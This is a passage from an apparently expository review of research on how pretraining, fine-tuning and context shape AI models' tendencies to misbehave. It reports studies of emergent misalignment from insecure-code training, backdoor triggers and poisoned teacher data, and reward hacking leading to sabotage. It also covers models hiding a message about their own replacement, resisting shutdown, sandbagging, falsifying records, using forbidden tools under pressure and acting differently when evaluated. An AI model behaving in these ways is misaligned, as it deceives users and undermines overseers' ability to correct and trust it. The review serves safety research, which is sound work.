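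The account's proponents are unsure how much of a model's behavior it covers. The network might have goals of its own and merely act out the assistant, or it might be a neutral simulator with no goals beyond those of its characters. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Users would be misled, but no character would be lying, so a check of the assistant's honesty could miss the problem.

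One experiment suggests that post-training changes more than the assistant character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model had to continue the message as the user. In one version, it wrote the coin result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

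They also warn that researchers may recognize patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the account look better supported than it is. Much more post-training could weaken the account further, although they did not notice this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Some details of a tendency already seem to come from post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a pretrained model often gives in to users, it is little help in predicting which questions will make the finished model give in.

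### When to add safety data, and whether it can be copied

A developer who adds safety data to pretraining must decide when to start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs, they also inserted a warning marker into harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

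With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Like the 4chan experiment, this suggests that a model needs some knowledge of harmful material to reject it. With a generation method that drops any draft likely to lead to the warning marker, starting at 0% worked best.

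The best time to start is less clear when further training follows. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on math problems to see how much safety would survive. For this case, they favor a start between 20% and 60% in their abstract but 0% or 20% in their chart's caption, so only 20% fits both. A later start also leaves less room for safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Starting early didn't obviously reduce the models' ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% with a start at 0% and 35.6% at 60%.

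Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for every model. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, therefore tried to copy safety from a specially pretrained model, SafeLM-1.7B, into models with ordinary pretraining. The ordinary model, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt. At each position in the answer, the safety-pretrained teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training reduces the difference

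Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the student's most likely tokens. The result is zero when the two agree. Because the student writes the answers, the teacher's corrections apply to mistakes the student actually makes.

Shang and colleagues compared this student with a model of the same size that had received only ordinary safety post-training. Later fine-tuning on math problems raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5.00 percentage points for the student and 11.58 for the other model. The student also scored 48.20% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.42% for its teacher. The method also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a small teacher can help a larger student.

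The students acquired this more durable safety after ordinary pretraining had ended, so a tendency's durability depends at least partly on what the model learns and how, not only on the training stage. Math problems are a mild test, though, and someone trying to remove the safety would use harmful examples.

Training on documents that resemble pretraining text doesn't guarantee durability either. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. That advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, which contradicts their claim, in the paper's list of contributions, that the effect survives later fine-tuning.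 Tice and colleagues, whose effect lasted, used about 500 million tokens of documents in their late versions, compared with about 5 million here, so the amount of text may explain the difference.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering pretraining data is better suited to removing dangerous knowledge than bad tendencies. A model may need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it, but it can refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing them.

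Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering reduced the models' lead over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a reduction of that size would lower a score of 55% to 45%. Filtering on this scale reduces dangerous knowledge but leaves much of it in place. The classifier may have missed some documents, and a model can probably work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

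A stricter filter catches more of the text it targets but discards more harmless text. Tice and colleagues designed their keyword filter to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. One of the flagged midtraining documents was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

Filtering is especially useful for openly released models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents filtering as a safeguard that resists this tampering. If the model never learned a topic, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the topic, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise. The lack of knowledge is therefore fixed for an attacker without these resources, but not for a well-equipped laboratory.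 The context can also supply the missing knowledge, since a user can paste a dangerous document into the conversation and a model with a search tool may find one.

Filtering also removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers with good reason to ask. Serving such users separately would normally require a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the knowledge within one model but control who can use it. During pretraining, the method, Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), directs what the model learns from each category of dangerous text into a separate module. The developer can then switch a module on for a trusted user and off for everyone else. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a single model trained this way behaved much like several models, each trained with a different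 category filtered out.

GRAM would let a developer change a model's dangerous knowledge at the time of use, while ordinary users still could not reach it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the largest systems. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor modules can separate the two.

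### Why later removal is less durable

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. This tends to last less well because training usually scores only the model's answers. A model that has lost the information gets the same score as one that still has it but no longer uses it when answering.

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information that post-training no longer rewards a model for using. They used controlled artificial settings where they knew what the model needed to represent. Post-training mostly either disconnected the information from the decision or reduced its share of the model's internal activity while leaving it in use, rather than erasing it. The researchers could still read the information inside the model. Gupta and colleagues had similarly found that training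 weakened the influence of misleading hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

Someone who wants the knowledge back may then only need to restore a connection, which takes far less training than learning the subject from scratch. Huang and colleagues found traces that let models relearn faster, and suggest that these could also explain why a little harmless retraining sometimes revives knowledge that developers thought they had removed. Later removal can still be improved. Shang and colleagues made it harder to reverse by applying their copying method to unlearning.

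## What fine-tuning adds, removes and weakens

Fine-tuning may leave most of a model's knowledge in place, but a few thousand examples can change how the model uses it. They can strengthen an unsafe tendency that the base model hardly had, spread a fault from one kind of task to many others, or accidentally weaken safety training.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Sycophancy is the tendency to favor agreeing with the user over being accurate. The consistency-training experiments described earlier tried to make models less easily swayed by a user's hint. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, investigated where this weakness comes from. They compared the base model with the finished assistant in five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice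 questions with and without a misleading cue, such as the remark "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" or a fake earlier reply in which the model had already picked the wrong option. The researchers counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

Four of the five base models hardly ever flipped. Llama's base model flipped 11 times and its assistant version about 5,950 times. These counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer right answers that can flip. Flip rates avoid this problem, and the researchers could calculate them for OLMo-2, an open model with published copies from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the rate rose from the base model's 5.3% to 57.7%, and the odds of a flip rose about 24-fold.

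The base models contained a weak trace of the tendency. The researchers gave them the same prompts and checked whether their activations distinguished questions where the finished assistant changed its answer from those where it didn't. Some of those questions might just be harder, so they repeated the check without the cue. In the four base models that rarely changed their answers, the cue improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the finished assistants, predictions from activations beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. The trace in the base models was clearest when the user made an explicit suggestion. Pretraining seems to let a model register the user's opinion, and fine-tuning makes the model much more likely to act on it.

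The exception was Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, whose base model flipped even more often than its assistant. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like an assistant before post-training. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

The stage-by-stage figures come from one model, and all the models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. The experiment also can't rule out that fine-tuning makes models more responsive to everything in the prompt, including misleading cues. Even so, a developer who wants a less sycophantic model has good reason to examine the first fine-tuning dataset before considering a new pretraining run.

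### How a narrow fault spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model that learns from one narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user complained about a husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

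In two controls, fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested did not have this effect. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not misbehave broadly. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

The bad examples don't have to contain words. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then deleted that instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models fine-tuned on these sequences gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. Format also mattered for the insecure-code models. All of them, including some that had seemed unaffected, misbehaved more when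 they had to write their answers as Python strings.

Askin and colleagues studied how misbehavior learned from one kind of question spreads to others. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misbehavior spread more strongly to the same task on a different topic than to a different task on the same topic. It was also more common on questions that leave room for a plausible bad answer. For example, an open question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. A tester who varies only the topic may therefore misjudge how far the misbehavior has spread.

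### How much the results vary

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

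Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterward, so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average over all datasets ranged from 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers. Their behavior hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the increase in misbehavior.

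The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may be why it changed less. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset.

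Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Also unlike Betley's group, they found an average rate of 0.00 misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions after fine-tuning the eight open models on insecure code. The same fine-tuning did increase discrimination (Δ = 0.18), which those questions did not detect. By contrast, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, also an open model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

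Models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. A developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell whether to worry about deception or discrimination.

Even minor features of the data can affect the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Researchers who report a quick repair should check that the good and bad answers don't differ in some irrelevant way.

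### A new character or lost safety training

Researchers explain emergent misalignment in two main ways. One explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that fine-tuning on bad examples teaches the model that the assistant is the kind of character who would behave that way. The other is that fine-tuning erodes the effects of earlier safety training, so the model reverts to the behavior of its base model.

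Giordani (2025) argues for the second reading in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The original assistant gave a low probability to a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the other two gave it higher and very similar probabilities. When continuing the phrase "I wish I could", the original assistant favored words such as "help" and "provide". The other two spread their predictions more widely and included words such as "control" and "erase".

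This resemblance is evidence of erosion, but erosion can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of this Qwen model, which had not been through the assistant's post-training. Training on insecure code made it misaligned, while training on secure code did not. If misalignment were only a return to the base model's behavior, the base model should not have become worse. The test was limited because the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web programming task, where it is hard to separate insecure code from malicious intent. The insecure-code models' continued refusals also count against a general loss of safety training.

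Giordani also provides some support for the first reading. He calculated how training on the same insecure code would change the assistant's parameters under two different prompts, one of which explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose. The two sets of changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, so what the model learns depends partly on the intention the example implies.

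The idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character doesn't fit all the evidence either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model told to play an evil character shows a different pattern of behavior from a fine-tuned one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the character explanations generalize, partly because they depend heavily on particular training datasets.

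The experiment with Llama-3.3-70B suggests that fine-tuning can change behavior while leaving useful internal structure in place, including a representation of honesty. The researchers found a direction linked to honesty in the original model's activations, then shifted the misaligned model's activations along it. The misaligned model's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The most likely account combines the two readings. Bad examples push the model toward a worse character, and safety training offers some resistance that further training can weaken.

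### Learning to cheat on rewards

A model can learn to misbehave broadly without bad examples to copy. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, which in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks would have included a program that fitted the faulty test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

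A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the model was repaired. As in the consistency-training experiments, the repair worked in situations like those in the training data and failed elsewhere. After other repairs, the misbehavior appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Whether pretraining determines the spread

If a model learns its idea of a bad character from pretraining text, the choice of text might determine how far a narrow fault can spread. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument of this kind by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who hold that general misalignment is a more stable result of fine-tuning than a fault confined to one task, and that it influences the model's predictions across the pretraining data more.

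Askin and colleagues tested the role of pretraining in an artificial world small enough for them to control all the data. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden "steps", and each step can appear as several strings of tokens, much as people can express one idea in different words. A domain determines which steps occur and in what order. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the steps, and every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, for example, the two answers are the last step and the first. The researchers labeled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful.

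In one experiment, researchers pretrained four copies of a small model on data in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the answers were misaligned. They then trained each copy to give the aligned answer in every combination of task and domain, fine-tuned it briefly on misaligned answers in one combination, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95.

| Task used for the last fine-tuning | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 32.5% misaligned pretraining | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 100% misaligned pretraining |
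|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15% to 18% at every level | 15% to 18% at every level |
| Hardest | About 7% | About 15% |

Pretraining made little difference to the spread for the easiest task but roughly doubled it for the hardest. The spread for the hardest task also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the fine-tuned combination, so the fault being stronger explains only part of the increase. The researchers suggest that when a model finds a task difficult, it relies more on what it learned about the misaligned answers during pretraining.

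These results give limited support to the claim that pretraining shapes the spread. The answers in this world have no moral content, so the experiment can't test whether models link different kinds of bad behavior through a character they have read about. Even the mildest mix had misaligned answers in almost a third of its examples, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that had rarely seen such answers would behave. Work with real text gives less hope of preventing the spread through pretraining. None of the four models that Tice and colleagues trained on different mixes of text about AI resisted emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found large differences between the models they tested, but those models also differ in size, design and post-training, so pretraining may not explain the differences.

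### What harmless fine-tuning weakens

Customers often fine-tune a model on ordinary questions and answers to suit it to their business. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this can make a model more willing to fulfill harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues investigated how reliably researchers can measure this effect. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and calculated the share each model fulfilled.

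Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, but the amount varied by chance. After four passes through the same dataset, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, and the variation was generally larger after fine-tuning. Given the same request for insults aimed at Asian students, one model criticized the user on one attempt and produced xenophobic abuse on another. A developer who compares two training methods with one run of each could easily mistake this chance variation for a real improvement.

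Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and this did far less damage. They conclude that new content in the answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, weakens safety. They describe the two models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the base versions. If they used those versions, ordinary fine-tuning may have taught the models to follow instructions of every kind, including harmful ones. A base model's own answers would teach it much less about following instructions, which would also explain why training on them did less damage. This possibility doesn't affect the evidence on chance variation, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that fine-tuning removed safety training.

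OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, a company that controls the fine-tuning service can limit the damage its customers do by accident.

Kaplan measured the effects of fine-tuning with more attention to error. To measure noise, he first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. He then fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, and it had a far larger effect than training on correct advice.

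One of the two, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. They looked worse only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose harmful behavior that safety tests run with reasoning on had missed. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, so part of the effect doesn't depend on what the model reasons about.

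### Who else can change a disposition

If a developer can easily improve a tendency, other people can often easily make it worse. Askin and colleagues misaligned a model with only 4,100 examples and 20 to 75 minutes on a single chip. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune on the more expensive of their two datasets. Almost any customer has the resources to do this, and once a developer has released a model openly, so does anyone with a suitable computer.

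A company can cause this change by accident, for example by fine-tuning a model on old code without noticing its security flaws, or on advice that contains mistakes. A few bad examples in a large dataset may do little harm. Betley and colleagues cite research in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. But that threshold applies to one kind of data, and Kaplan's results suggest that a model can change before the change shows in its answers.

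Someone can also cause the change deliberately. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. An attacker who can slip examples into a training dataset might therefore produce a model that passes ordinary tests and still misbehaves when the word appears.

Training data can make a model misaligned even after a developer has checked it for harmful content. Many developers train a new model on a teacher model's answers, and the student can pick up the teacher's misalignment even when the prompts are harmless. Askin and colleagues kept only the answers from their misaligned teachers that a judge rated as at least fairly well aligned. Llama students trained on those answers still misbehaved in 57.6% of tests, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. When the answers were to mathematics problems, the students'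 rate was lower, at 25.6%. Developers therefore need to know which model wrote the training data, as well as what the data contain.

In the same experiments, aligned teachers brought misaligned students back close to their original behavior. But a developer can repair only the versions it controls and knows about. When a customer fine-tunes a model, they create a version that the developer's propensity tests never covered, even if every example in the customer's data is harmless.

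## How much the situation changes what a model does

An operator who can't change a model's parameters can still change how often it misbehaves by changing its context. Context resembles the acute risk factors in offender assessment, which can shift within days or hours, except that a model's context can change from one task to the next. Because researchers can set the context and hold everything else constant, they can find out which parts of it cause misbehavior.

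### Twelve features of the situation

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, registered their main questions in advance and ran 628,653 tests on 23 models. They built 11 simulated work settings, or environments, in which a model could engage in unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions it takes on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, an email assistant can fail to send a message its user asked for. A separate language model judged whether the behavior had occurred.

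The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They call six of them strategic because these affect whether misbehaving would serve a goal, but they admit that the division is a judgment call.

| Factor | Type | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether the model's goal clashes with people's goals | Among the largest |
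| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat | Smaller, less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | Smaller, less consistent |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether someone will review its actions | Seldom large, inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the act would achieve its purpose | Small |
| Warning | Nonstrategic | Whether the instructions discourage misbehavior | Among the largest |
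| Independence | Nonstrategic | Whether to act alone or consult people | Among the largest |
| Reasoning advice | Nonstrategic | How to think about the task | Smaller, usually as expected |
| Filler | Nonstrategic | How much irrelevant material is present | Depends on the developer |
| Date | Nonstrategic | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning label | Nonstrategic | The tag that marks off the model's reasoning | Very small |

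To separate these effects, they fitted a logistic regression:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

P is the probability that a particular model misbehaves in a particular environment, and exp is the exponential function. F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, such as "conflict" or "no conflict". Each c is a number the fit assigns to a setting, and a higher c means more misbehavior. The intercept b is the starting level for that model in that environment.

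These numbers add up on the log-odds scale, so each factor multiplies the odds. If b is −3 and every c is zero, the model misbehaves 4.7% of the time. If a goal conflict adds 0.69, the odds double and the rate rises to 9.0%. A second factor of the same size doubles the odds again and raises the rate to about 17%.

In the formula, each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are, so it would miss an interaction like the one in the earlier invented example, where a deadline weakened the effect of better fine-tuning. The researchers checked a few combinations of model and environment. Even a fuller version of the regression, with details specific to each environment, captured only about half of the predictable variation on average.

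Goal instructions and goal conflicts increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, and the effect was largest in three Claude models from late 2025. Much of the effect in these three models came from the environment with the unsent email. They almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent, though it may be reasonable caution.

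Strategic and nonstrategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behavior. Whether the act would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences. However, the models may have overlooked the cues about whether it would work, because these were often subtle, while several paragraphs might spell out a goal conflict.

### Why changes reveal more than rates

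Across all the tests, the models misbehaved 21% of the time, but this figure is almost meaningless because the researchers ran more tests where they expected to learn more and favored settings likely to produce misbehavior. A single model's overall rate is hardly more informative. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the environments, but in the eleventh it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think confusion about the task explains some of the cases in that environment.

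Researchers study changes in the rate of unsafe behavior because these can distinguish between explanations. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario designed to provoke resistance. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that it could push a model into almost anything. If the researchers remove the threat and the model interferes just as often, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

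The same problem arises when one model resists shutdown less than another. The first model might care less about its survival, or it might be less willing to interfere with any procedure people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Researchers can get more direct evidence of which is right by comparing how often each model interferes when doing so would save it with how often it interferes when doing so wouldn't.

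But such comparisons are open to the circular analysis described earlier if researchers tune a test under only one condition until misbehavior appears. Some of these environments needed about a dozen modifications. The researchers tried each modification on randomly chosen settings, but 75% of the tests included a goal conflict, so tuning may have favored the conflict condition and exaggerated its effect. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the efficacy factor was even less balanced, at 85% to 15%, and its effect was small.

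A scenario designed to provoke misbehavior is also not typical of ordinary use, even when its settings are chosen at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which factors matter in such scenarios than about how often deployed models misbehave.

### A reason, an opening or pressure

Qi and colleagues sort the conditions in a test using criminologists' theories about what leads people to break rules. They take four elements from Wolfe and Hermanson's 2004 fraud diamond: pressure, opportunity, rationalization and capability. They also include the capable guardian, a person who could prevent the offense, from routine activity theory, which explains crime partly by the absence of such a person.

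In these tests, pressure is anything that changes what the model or someone else stands to gain or lose. Opportunity depends on whether the permitted and forbidden routes are open. A rationalization is a reason or authorization for the forbidden act itself. Capability is what the act requires of the model, and a guardian is a notice that someone may be checking.

In the experiment, seven open models did three kinds of task. In the first, the model fills in a record from given facts and misbehaves by falsifying it. In the second, it has a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warns against. In the third, it answers questions and misbehaves by deliberately doing badly. The planned total was 39,165 episodes, of which 25,200 were single questions in the third task.

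The models gave false information more often when they were given a reason to. When an internal reporting rule conflicted with the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. The rate rose in 18 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario and fell in none. In the third task, an instruction that offered a safety reason for answering wrongly reduced accuracy by 19.6 to 39.3 percentage points on hazardous questions, but by at most 3.8 points on harmless ones.

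Opportunity also mattered. When the normal tool failed permanently instead of briefly, models used the risky tool more often in 18 of 21 combinations and less often in none. Inability doesn't explain these results. For example, the same models filled in the record faithfully in 94.5% of episodes under the ordinary reporting rule.

Pressure did not consistently raise or lower the rate of false records. A sentence about incentives slightly lowered the average rate, from 36.7% to 32.5%. A sentence stating a preferred outcome raised the rate for medical claims from 37.5% to 45.3% but lowered it for reports of album sales from 88.7% to 81.5%.

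The guardian condition, a notice that the model was being evaluated, had a weak effect, reducing false records from 32.4% to 25.4% in the main comparison. In the third task, six of the seven models lost slightly more accuracy on hazardous questions than on harmless ones after the notice. The task required the model's best effort, so those wrong answers were not an improvement, even if they looked like caution.

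The rationalization result is hard to interpret because the researchers supplied the justification in the prompt. People who commit fraud usually find their own excuse, whereas these models may simply have followed an instruction that came with one, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. This explanation also fits the UK results, in which three of the four strongest factors were instructions about goals, independence or misbehavior. Models seem to respond more reliably to instructions than to text about what is at stake.

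### Why studies disagree about pressure

Two other experiments also found that pressure mattered less than the available routes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut. Each task had eight versions, most of which differed from a baseline in one respect. The models took the shortcut or tampered with a control in only 5.1% of the 1,680 samples. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while saying that success was critical had no comparable effect. In *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), violations became common only when an agent had lost track of its limits and also had a way to cross them.

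In 2025, by contrast, *PropensityBench* had found that models used forbidden tools more often under pressure. Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models on simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. On average, the models used a forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the highest level of pressure. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool.

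The way the benchmark applies pressure explains part of the disagreement. Each scenario starts with a plain request, followed by up to 12 messages that apply one kind of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to the model. The messages grow more urgent, and their senders rise in rank from automated systems to senior executives. The model has up to 12 turns after each message, and using the forbidden tool even once counts as a failure.

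A model has up to 156 turns in which to fail under pressure, compared with 12 without pressure. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had the same chance of failing in each of 13 rounds, it would fail in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of scenarios even if the pressure had no effect. Its actual failure rate under pressure was 46.1%. The calculation is crude because the rounds of a scenario aren't independent, but it shows how much the extra turns alone could raise the failure rate.

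Extra time can't explain every result. The same calculation gives about 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual score. Many failures came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's, but each new message also restarts a model that has given up or run out of turns. Sending the same number of neutral reminders would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

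The studies also differ in whether the model has a permitted way to finish.

| Study | Form of pressure | Permitted route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 messages of rising intensity | Always fails | Misuse rises sharply |
| Qi and colleagues, risky-tool task | One added passage, mild or strong | Fails briefly or permanently | No consistent direction |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A statement that success is critical | Open | No comparable rise |

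Blocking a route raised misbehavior in both later studies, so some of the misuse in *PropensityBench* probably comes from the safe tool's constant failure. That failure can't explain all of it, because Qi and colleagues also tested pressure with the normal tool permanently broken. Across eight kinds of pressure and 21 combinations of model and scenario, risky-tool use rose in 28 of the 168 comparisons, fell in 43 and stayed the same in 97.

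However, each of those comparisons had at most six episodes per side. With six episodes, a rise from 20% to 40% is about one extra incident, so the unchanged results are weak evidence that pressure does nothing. The researchers also did not calibrate how strong their pressure was. A single passage about stakes does not seem to raise misbehavior reliably, but repeated demands may well do so when the permitted way of doing the task keeps failing.

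These findings also help explain why one instruction stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The instruction removed the models' reason to cheat and gave them a permitted alternative.

### What a rate describes

The rate of misbehavior in use depends on how often each condition occurs:

overall rate = Σ (share of tasks under a condition × rate under that condition)

Suppose an agent uses a forbidden tool in 1% of tasks when the permitted tool works and in 30% when that tool is permanently broken. With no change to the agent's parameters, its overall rate depends on how often the permitted tool is broken. The rate is 15.5% in a test where half the tasks have a broken tool, about 1.6% in real use if 2% of tasks have one, and 30% during an outage that breaks the tool for everyone.

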